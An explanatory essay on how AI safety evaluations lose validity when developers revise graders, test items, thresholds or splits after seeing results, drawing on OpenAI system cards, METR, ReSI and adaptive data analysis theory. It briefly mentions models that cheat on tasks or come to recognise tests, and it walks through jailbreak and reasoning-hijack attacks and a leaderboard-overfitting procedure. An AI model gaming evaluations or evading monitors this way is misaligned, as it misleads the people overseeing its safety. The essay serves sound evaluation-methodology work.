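# Keeping AI safety evaluations valid when the tests are revised between rounds

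## What a safety evaluation claims, and what can change between rounds

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or behaves badly, for instance by giving instructions for self-harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run some of their own. The results help decide whether a model is released and with which safeguards. New models appear every few months, so testing comes in rounds, and between rounds the people in charge often change the test too, by dropping questions, rewriting the scoring or moving the pass mark. They usually have good reasons, but they have usually also seen the results, and changing a test after seeing the results can make a model look safer than it is.

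### A low score and a faulty grader

One of OpenAI's tests for its GPT-5 models, for example, gives a model an image and a text that together ask for disallowed content about self-harm. An automated grader labels each answer, and the score is the share of answers it does not mark unsafe. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.976, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 0.936. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) called the drop a regression and said the company was working on improvements. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing.) GPT-5.2 Thinking followed a month later and scored 0.941, barely higher. This time staff read through the failures by hand and found that the grader had flagged some acceptable answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concluded that the model met the company's safety requirements for launch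 and left fixing the grader for later.

So the model did poorly, the team found fault with the scoring, and the model passed. What should an outsider now believe about it?

The staff may well be right, since graders make mistakes and a person who reads the answers can judge them better than one who reads only the score. OpenAI's investigations also don't always end in the model's favour. GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, scored 0.878 on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals), down from its predecessor's 0.976. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to the model.

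But OpenAI describes a review of the failures, which can only raise a model's score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 are harmful. The grader catches 20 of those, misses 10, and wrongly flags 30 harmless answers, for a failure rate of 5%. A flawless review of the 50 flagged answers clears the 30 harmless ones and lowers the rate to 2%. The true rate is 3%. Every correction was right, but the corrected rate is still too low because nobody checked the unflagged answers, which include the 10 harmful ones the grader missed.

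If a faulty grader explains the low score in December, it may also explain part of the November drop, which OpenAI had read as real. But the grader may equally have lowered GPT-5 Thinking's score, in which case the gap between the models would remain after the grader was fixed. OpenAI did not publish how many failures it overturned or what score a launch requires.

On the same image test, OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 Instant at 0.992, up from 0.960 six months before, and GPT-5.2 Instant at 0.991, up from 0.979. Either a repaired grader or a better model could explain such a rise, so these figures do not settle the question. OpenAI notes that it takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested earlier.

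The case for GPT-5.2 Thinking is stronger than the score of 0.941 suggests, but weaker than it would be if a grader chosen beforehand had given a high score. How much weaker depends on facts the scores don't show, above all whether anyone would have checked the grader if the first score had been 0.98.

Hand review of this kind is common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that losses on automated safety tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. It also reports that the company had refined the tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats this warning.

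### The parts of a test

An *evaluation suite* is the set of test items, prompts, scoring rules and pass thresholds used to judge a model's safety. A *round* is one run of a suite on one model version, after which people see the results and may change the model or the suite. A *revision* is any change between rounds to the items, prompting, scoring, threshold or stopping rule.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs argues that the harm rate an evaluation observes depends jointly on the model, the way testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. On OpenAI's test for hateful content, the published score for one model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was 0.923 in December 2025, 0.979 in March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking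 System Card*) and 0.927 in April 2026 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*). By September, OpenAI was warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

Test items are the most visible thing to revise. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI made its jailbreak test harder by removing all the examples on which every one of its models had been consistently safe. The test had otherwise reached *saturation*, meaning that models scored so near the limit that it no longer distinguished between them. Removing items can also raise scores. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, against 0.943 for its predecessor, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Removing those requests would be reasonable, and the score would go up. Developers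 sometimes withdraw a whole test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* announced that it was withdrawing two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. The new model had done worse on both, and staff judged that much of the decline came from faults in the tests.

Changes to scoring are harder to see from outside and can matter as much. *HealthBench*, a test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI began to subtract points for length. GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before the adjustment and trailed it by 50.9 to 57.7 afterward. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) gives a cleaner example from a public test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The test's maintainers had changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. Applying the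 new criteria to recordings of 800 old runs flipped 77 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the order of two models.

Prompting covers the wording of requests, the tools a model may use and the number of tries it gets. Poor prompting biases tests of dangerous ability toward finding a model safe, because it makes the model look incapable. OpenAI therefore treats its capability results as a lower bound on what a model could do with better prompting or further training.

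The threshold is the score at which a model passes, and a small change to it can reverse the verdict when a test has few items. In *ReSI* (2026), a study of models that improve their own safety over successive rounds, a candidate model's rate of answering 50 harmless requests must not fall by more than 3 percentage points. Each lost request lowers the rate by 2 points, so a model that loses one passes and a model that loses two fails. Raising the limit from 3 points to 4 would let the second model pass. The stopping rule, which sets when testing ends, can also affect the verdict. A team that adds another batch of prompts after a bad result, but stops after a good one, is running a different test from a team that always uses the same number of prompts.

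Finally, the developer can change the model itself. Everyone hopes a failed test will lead to retraining, but the validity of the next score depends on what the developer learned from the last one.

### Who sees what in between

*Feedback* is whatever information from one round reaches the people who shape the next. It ranges from a single pass or fail to full transcripts. A choice is *adaptive* if someone makes it based on earlier results on the same data. Feedback makes adaptive choices possible.

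An old remedy in machine learning is to split the data. A *development set* contains test items that developers may inspect and use freely while they improve a model or a test. A *sealed test set* contains items that are kept from everyone who shapes the model or the suite and used only for the final judgement. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) describes how public competitions add a layer between the two, a set of hidden items on which entrants see their ranking but never the data. According to Gal, this middle layer can't also serve for the final judgement, because entrants can fit their systems to hidden items even if they learn only whether they did better than before. Theorists who study data reuse have proved formal bounds on this effect.

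Real test suites often fall between open and sealed. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.997 on a set of attacks hidden in emails, where GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 0.575, but OpenAI states that the test items came from the same data as its training material and so do not show how the model would cope with new kinds of attack. The fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra were closer to sealed. OpenAI reports that half the prompts came from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. *ReSI* reports that its final evaluation includes some of the items that guided the choice of model, and it does not count those results as independent evidence.

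Gal points out that testers who worry about malicious users have two conflicting tasks. They design the measure and close loopholes that exaggerate the risk, which lowers the estimate. They also act as a *red team*, attacking the model to find its weaknesses, which raises the estimate. A team that does both can go easy on the attack without noticing, or can tune its attacks on the items meant for the final count. Gal wants different people to do the two tasks.

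### Why false clearance is the error to limit

An evaluation can hold back a model that is safe enough, or it can give a *false clearance* by passing one that is not. A needless delay wastes time and money, but another round of testing can correct the mistake. After a false clearance, the released model can hurt people before anyone notices the error.

Statisticians deal with unequal errors through the choice of a *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands until the data tell against it. A standard test caps the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, often at 5%. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, or false positive. If false clearance is the error to cap, then the null has to be "the model is unsafe", and the evaluation has to earn its way out of that presumption. (The vocabulary invites confusion here. When OpenAI writes of a grader's false positives, it means harmless answers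 that the grader flagged. Under a null of "unsafe", the false positive is the pass that the model did not deserve.)

If the null is "the model is safe" or "the new model is no worse than the old one", a small and sloppy test favours release, because weak data rarely reject any null. In May 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual material, and explained that comparable meant not statistically significantly different. The score for hateful content had fallen from 0.904 to 0.827. That fall may be noise, but a test that cannot tell a fall of that size from noise has not shown that the new model is as safe as the old one. The null should instead be that the model is unsafe, or worse than the old one, so that whoever wants to release it needs enough data to reject that null.

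The choice of null hypothesis also determines which revisions to worry about, namely those that turn a fail into a pass. A revision that only makes the evaluation harder to pass cannot raise the risk of false clearance, whatever prompted it.

### What a clean sheet is worth before any revision

How much has a developer shown in the best case, where a model goes through a fixed test suite once without failing?

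If the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is exactly 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for any sizeable *n* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher harm rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the evaluator can reject it. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Zero failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited benchmark AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. Whether that is reassuring depends on the traffic, because the test can't rule out more than 5,000 harmful answers a day from a service that receives a million such requests daily.

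Kaur also runs the calculation in reverse, starting from a harm rate and working out how often a model with that rate would pass the evaluation with no harm observed. She calls such a pass false certification.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
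| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight public suites that Kaur examined have at least that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, about 3,000 prompts are needed, but the largest of the eight suites has only 2,100.

A test with no harmful responses does even less to distinguish between two low harm rates. The *likelihood ratio* measures how well a result distinguishes two hypotheses. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Suppose a developer says that new training halved the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful responses is 59% at the higher rate and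 77% at the lower one, which gives a ratio of 0.77. For someone who began undecided between the two, this result would lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would give a ratio of about 0.07 and lower that probability from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur still considers safety benchmarks useful. They work well for common harms but fail for rare ones, and the boundary can be calculated. If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test with no harmful responses cannot even double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis once the harm rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without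 a harmful response at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

The same formula shows how much revising one verdict can matter. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which favours the higher rate. If someone then decides that the grader was wrong about that answer, the ratio drops to 0.77. This one change halves the odds that the model has the higher rate, while the other 519 answers together shift them by less than a quarter. For rare harms, then, the decision to overturn one failure can affect the result more than the rest of the test. That is fine if the decision is right, but if it is a judgement call made by people who want to launch, most of the evidence depends on their judgement.

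All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors tend to write groups of prompts as variations on a template. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they are equivalent to about 153. Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last.

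One such trial can still provide strong evidence. If an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, and it fails to break a given model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A plain benchmark needs roughly 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those percentages are Kaur's illustration, and measuring real ones requires a reference model that testers know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers often build such models, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed on them.

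### Chance, validity and choice

The last few paragraphs deal only with chance. An unsafe model can pass because the prompts in the test happen not to elicit unsafe behavior, and the remedy is to use more prompts.

Adding prompts does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Gal gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected laboratory conditions and cut their emissions during the test, then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. A test can also measure the wrong thing when nobody is cheating. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Even without such data, if a harm comes from a kind of request that the test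 rarely samples, finding no failures puts no upper limit on how often that harm will occur in use.

Choices made after seeing results are a separate problem, because the 5% in the rule of three applies only to a procedure fixed in advance. If a team looks for faults in the grader only when the score is bad, its chance of passing an unsafe model is higher than 5%, and nobody knows by how much. Retesting with fresh prompts after a failure also raises that chance, since each attempt gives the model another opportunity to pass by luck.

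The problem is hard because people usually discover that a test measures the wrong thing by looking at its results. Gal helped to run a competition in which AI systems marked brain tumours on scans and had to indicate where their markings were uncertain. Entrants found ways to score well without building safer tools, so the organisers changed the measure for the following year. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for AI agents in emergency medicine, six bugs were discovered only after the developers had circulated results. Rescoring the old runs changed 611 verdicts, 602 of them from satisfied to unsatisfied. Without a revision, those undeserved passes would have remained.

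Four schools of thought give different advice about revising a test between rounds. Theorists of reused data warn that a test loses part of its guarantee whenever its results shape the next model or the next suite, so evaluators must limit feedback. Critics of flexible analysis add that a team that runs only one analysis can still mislead itself if different data would have led it to choose another. Statisticians who design adaptive clinical trials, in which doses or patient numbers may change partway, accept revisions provided that the plan specifies the possible changes and the rules for making them before the trial starts. Many people who build AI evaluations think leaving a test unchanged is more dangerous than revising it, because models become too capable for it, learn its answers or come to recognise it.

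## How developers and evaluators have revised their tests: documented cases

How suspicious a revision is depends largely on what prompted it. A test can have some faults that make models look more dangerous than they are and others that make them look safer. A team that checks the test only after a result suggests the model is unsafe will mostly find faults that exaggerate danger, because those faults help produce such results. Fixing them makes the model look safer. A team that checks after a surprisingly good result will mostly find faults that hide danger, and fixing them makes the model look more dangerous. When something unrelated to the score prompts the check, such as a routine comparison of two programs, the fixes can shift the result either way.

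Few published accounts give enough detail to tell which of these happened. The most detailed come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and from two 2026 research papers that report problems in their own testing.

### Bad results and the search for a fault

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.2 Thinking is a plain case, since a low score led staff to reread the flagged answers and blame the grader.

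Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, also traced a bad result to the test, but on stronger evidence. They study models that take an image together with a written request. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if the food has spoiled, so a good safety check has to use both the image and the request. The team trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to flag unsafe requests. To test whether a probe used the request, they retrained it with the request deleted. On two public benchmarks, the probe trained without the request did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. This seemed to show that the probes ignored the request.

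The team then examined the benchmarks' labels without using a model. In both benchmarks, the image alone determined whether an item was labeled unsafe. One of them, MSSBench, pairs each of its 578 images with several requests, and an image's label is the same for every request. Using the request could not improve a probe's predictions, so no probe could have passed the check.

It was still unclear whether anything could pass the check. Zhang and colleagues built a new set from 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request, and repeated the procedure. The probes scored between 0.87 and 0.96 with the request included, where the score is the chance of ranking a random unsafe item above a random safe one. Their score fell to 0.50 without the request, no better than guessing.

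The count of labels is good evidence because it would have been the same if the probes had done well. OpenAI's hand review lacked that independence from the results because it covered only flagged answers.

The new set was also flawed, because a probe scored 0.96 even when a blank grey canvas replaced the photograph, so the wording alone was enough to reveal the answer. The team replaced it with 600 groups, each crossing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the picture and a request to act. Only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe, and a rule that uses just the picture or just the words can pick out the unsafe case in at most half the groups. A probe that read the larger model's state partway through its processing did so in 95.8%. The paper reports all three versions of the test, so readers can see why the first two were replaced.

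### Results that were too good

The same project also had to correct an inflated result. The team had first split MSSBench into training and test items by the wording of the request. Because the benchmark reuses photographs, 58.5% of its items shared an image with an item on the other side of the split. Under this split, a probe on the larger model caught 88.0% of unsafe test items at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. A rival method, in which the model processes the input a second time under safety instructions, caught 76.1% and took about 400 times as long.

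The probe had beaten the second pass on the first split, but when Zhang and colleagues divided the items so that no photograph fell on both sides, it caught 29.9% of unsafe requests and the second pass caught 55.8%. A developer who installed the probe because of its first result would have missed about seven in ten unsafe requests that came with new photographs. The first split leaked so badly that a lookup on image file size, with no AI model, recovered every test label.

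Developers may also revise a test because models score so well that it leaves too little to measure, even if nobody suspects a fault. OpenAI did this when it removed the jailbreak prompts that all its models handled safely. *ReSI*, the study of self-improving models, builds a change of test into its procedure. An automated system trains many candidate models and normally ranks them on 128 requests held back from a public jailbreak collection. If the model entering a round already fails on fewer than 5% of these, the system instead ranks its candidates on 50 requests from H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's written reasoning.

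The switch to H-CoT makes sense. In one recorded round for a Qwen model, the three pilot candidates failed on 0%, 0% and 0.78% of the old requests, which gave almost no basis for choosing between them. On H-CoT, they failed on 30%, 16% and 30%.

But H-CoT is also one of the paper's final tests, again with 50 requests, where it serves as an attack unseen in training. The team had already used it late in that round to choose between two saved versions of the model. The version saved after 20 training steps failed on 4% of H-CoT requests, and the version saved after 50 steps failed on 8%. The team kept the 20-step version, and 4% is the H-CoT figure in the final results.

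On 50 requests, that is the difference between two failures and four. If both versions had a true failure rate of 6% and their answers were independent, the lower of the two scores would average about 4% and the higher about 8%. Luck could therefore explain the entire gap, but not the fall from 72% before training. The overlap probably makes the final score look a few points better than it should, without accounting for the main improvement.

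X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, offers a cleaner comparison because the selection rule does not use it. The Qwen model's failure rate on X-Teaming fell from 80.5% to 17.0%. MAGIC, a rival training method, also reached 17.0%, though its failure rate on H-CoT was 32%, compared with 4% for *ReSI*'s method. For Qwen, then, *ReSI*'s method beat MAGIC only on H-CoT, the attack used for selection. On a second model, Ministral, it beat MAGIC by a wide margin on both attacks.

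The study describes its evaluation protocol as fixed across rounds, but the recorded Qwen round departs from the written settings. Its full-scale stage checked for needless refusals on 100 harmless requests instead of the specified 50. The pilots' scores of 99.6% and 99.2% are impossible with 50 or 100 requests and fit the full set of 250. The round also scored instruction-following by whole prompt, while the written rule counts individual instructions. These differences could matter because the winning version cleared both limits by one percentage point, with 98% on the harmless requests (97% required) and 96% on instruction-following (95% required). An earlier version had failed on instruction-following with 92%.

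### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Because it tests ability, a high score is the worrying result, and a saturated test can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest tasks.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and editing 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

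METR had been publishing estimates from the old suite for months, so it knew those results when it chose the new tasks. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too weak or too awkward to run. The horizons below are in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
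| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for the weakest models and raised them for the strongest, so progress looked faster. The doubling time of models' horizons, counted from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. Because the revision raised the estimates of what the newest models can do, it cannot have made evaluators more likely to wrongly clear those models as safe.

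A *bridging run* runs the old and new versions of a test on the same models so that the results can be compared. METR did this for both its tasks and its software, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The new tasks therefore raised o3's horizon under either software, while the new software lowered it on the old tasks and made little difference on the new ones.

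METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR points out about the doubling time, the intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. Another weakness is that METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and has estimated the times for the rest.

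In January the larger suite already had few tasks that the latest models could not do, and by March METR was describing it as saturating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such scoring depends on the scorers' judgement, which could also change in a later revision.

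Sometimes a test stops working because people's habits change. METR also studies how much AI speeds up software developers. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR is redesigning those studies.

### Mistakes in the machinery

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it calculates horizons. For each model it fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

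σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program should have chosen the values that best fit the data, but it also applied a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds on most tasks in the suite, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

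The same correction generally raised the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. This horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so if *h* is 12 hours, it is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5. The correction therefore made the newest models look less able on one measure and more reliable on the other. METR gives no sign that an unwelcome score prompted the change, and it published estimates with and without the penalty for all models.

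METR then tried other analysis choices that it considered just as reasonable, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Excluding publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5–10%. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

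In another experiment, METR changed the data to show Opus 4.6 succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was better than the model's real performance, because the curve was no longer fitted to a few failures on easy tasks.

METR published an estimate based on private tasks beside its main estimate. If it had quietly switched to private tasks after seeing these numbers, the most capable model would have looked 40% less capable, and METR could have defended the switch. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

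Zhang and colleagues found one of their errors through a rule that two independently written programs must agree on every key quantity. The programs gave different answers about which items belonged to which part of the data, because a script had paired two lists of different lengths and misplaced almost every item. Fixing the error changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the central conclusion about whether the probe beat the second pass. The team kept the old tables, arguing that deleting them would have made the discovery of a bug look like a change of mind. Because the rule applies whatever the results are, it can catch errors that make the results look better as well as those that make them look worse.

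### What the public record leaves out

The public record does not show how many graders, prompt sets or model versions a developer tried and dropped before the ones it reported. People disagree about whether testing model snapshots until one passes is a problem, but outsiders usually lack the count they would need to apply either side's argument.

Even the open accounts are incomplete. *ReSI*'s default settings allow up to ten small pilot trials and sixteen full-scale ones per round. The paper traces one round for one model, with three pilots, one expanded trial and two saved versions from the last stage. For the other models it gives only the winning recipes. METR's January announcement omits how many candidate tasks failed its quality checks. METR does publish its code and raw data, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old series beside the new one. METR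 also warns there that it may skip some models for lack of capacity.

The vision-language paper comes closest to a full history. It lists eleven claims that the team made and later withdrew, each with the measurement that overturned it. One was that the probe was 543 times faster than a second pass, a ratio that came from dividing timings taken at different batch sizes. But a team can try many analyses for each claim it writes down, and only one entry reports how many were tried. That entry describes a training method that showed no significant benefit after a correction for 32 tests. The authors also admit that they cannot prove to outsiders when they set each decision rule. They say they made all the corrections before submission, so without the list a reader would have seen only the final version.

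Documented cases are unlikely to be typical. A team that keeps its old tables and publishes its mistakes is probably more careful than one that does neither, so these examples cannot show how often other teams' revisions favour the model.

In each of the cases below, people or their automated system had seen results before the test changed.

| Revision | What prompted it | Old and new both published? | Which way the result moved |
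|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rereads GPT-5.2 Thinking's flagged answers | Bad score | No corrected count | In the model's favour |
| Zhang and colleagues replace a check that probes could not pass | Bad result | Yes | In the probes' favour |
| Zhang and colleagues keep shared photographs out of the test | Leak behind a good score; trigger not stated | Yes | Unsafe items caught fell from 88.0% to 29.9% |
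| *ReSI* ranks candidates on H-CoT | Good score | Yes, for the recorded round | Higher failure rates |
| METR enlarges its task suite | High ability scores and faulty tasks | Yes, for 14 of 33 models | Newest models more capable, GPT-4 less |
| METR removes the curve penalty | Error in the calculation | Yes | 50% horizons of recent models down by up to 20%, 80% horizons generally up |

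## The view that a reused test loses its guarantee

*ReSI* used the same 50 attack requests to choose a model and to report its final score, which probably inflated the score by a few points. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what happens when people use the same test repeatedly, so that each new model depends partly on the scores of earlier models.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) begin *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* by noting that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before they gather data, while in practice analysts get ideas from the data and test them on the same data. Textbooks advise collecting fresh data for each such idea. That works, but a team with a fixed amount of data and 100 ideas can use only a hundredth of the data to test each one, so in practice people reuse their test sets.

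In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) calls attempts to limit what data scientists do in practice ill-fated and proposes to make reusing test data safe instead. A developer's safety suite is roughly like one of Hardt's examples, a benchmark that a company uses to check improvements to a system before deploying them.

### Questions fixed in advance

In this theory, a test is a sample used to answer questions about a population. A question is any rule that gives each test item a number between 0 and 1. For example, the rule might give 1 to a prompt that a certain model handles safely and 0 to a prompt that it doesn't. The score is the average over the test items, and it should approximate the true value, which is the average over the whole population of prompts. Testing a new model creates a new question, and so does applying a new grader to the old model's answers, so the theory applies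 to revisions of the test suite as well as of the model.

Suppose a test has *n* items drawn independently from the population, and someone has chosen a question before seeing any of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the score misses the truth by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). With *k* such questions, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k*exp(−2ε²*n*) equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

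ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n* ).

With 1,000 items, 100 questions and a δ of 5%, ε is 0.064, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores lie within 6.4 points of the truth. The margin would be 4.3 points for a single question and 8.0 points for 10,000. It grows slowly as questions are added because *k* is inside a logarithm.

The calculation fails once a question depends on earlier answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how badly it can fail, using an attack that requires no skill.

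### A vote among coin tosses

Blum and Hardt study competitions in which entrants submit predictions, see how they scored on hidden labels and try again. Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts with secret labels, harmful or harmless, and scores any filter by the share of prompts it labels correctly. An entrant who has never read any of the prompts can do the following.

1. Fill in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every prompt.
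2. Submit them all. The scores scatter around 50%, mostly within 3 points.
3. Discard the sheets that scored below 50% and keep the rest, about 50 of them.
4. Make a final sheet by majority vote, giving each prompt the label that most of the kept sheets gave it.

On average, a kept sheet has 51.3% of the labels right. Different sheets have errors on different prompts, so the majority answer is right more often than any single sheet, and the final sheet scores about 57%. On prompts outside the 1,000, the same procedure guesses at random and scores 50%.

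Blum and Hardt prove that the vote inflates the score by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), which omits a constant factor. For this vote the factor is about 0.22. With 100 sheets and 1,000 prompts, √(*k*/*n*) is 0.32, or about 30 points, and multiplying by the factor gives the 7 points. A gain of 30 points takes about 2,200 sheets.

| Coin-toss sheets submitted | Margin if every question were fixed in advance | Inflation from the vote |
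|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 21 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 46 points |

The trick gains less than ordinary sampling error with ten sheets, but with 1,000 it gains nearly three times the margin that the usual formula gives.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the data are pure noise, and every attribute averages zero in the population. The analyst adds the attributes into an index, first flipping the sign of any that average below zero in the sample. With 100 attributes and 1,000 records, the index averages about 0.25 standard deviations above zero in the sample, although its true average is zero. An index fixed in advance would usually average within 0.06 standard deviations of zero. A team does something similar when it tries 100 small changes to a model, keeps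 those that raised its safety score and ships them together.

Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the largest possible score inflation from reusing a test shrinks as the number of possible labels per item grows, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with the number of items. A filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless has only two labels, so it doesn't benefit from this reduction.

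### How much each kind of feedback gives away

The simplest defence is to count what the developer has learned. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reason as follows. If all the feedback so far fits into *b* bits, meaning *b* yes-or-no answers, then the developer can have heard at most 2^*b* different things. Each of those would have led to one particular next question. All 2^*b* of these possible questions count as fixed in advance, because anyone who knew how the developer makes decisions could have listed them before the test began. The developer's actual question is one of them. So the ordinary bound still holds for the next score if 2^*b* takes the place of *k*:

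ε = √( (ln(2/δ) + *b* ln 2) / 2*n* ).

For a test of 1,000 items and a δ of 5%, this gives the following margins.

| What the developer has learned so far | Bits | Margin for the next score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Pass or fail in each of ten rounds | 10 | 7.3 points |
| The exact score in each of ten rounds | about 100 | 19 points |
| Which of the 1,000 items failed, in one round | 1,000 | 59 points |

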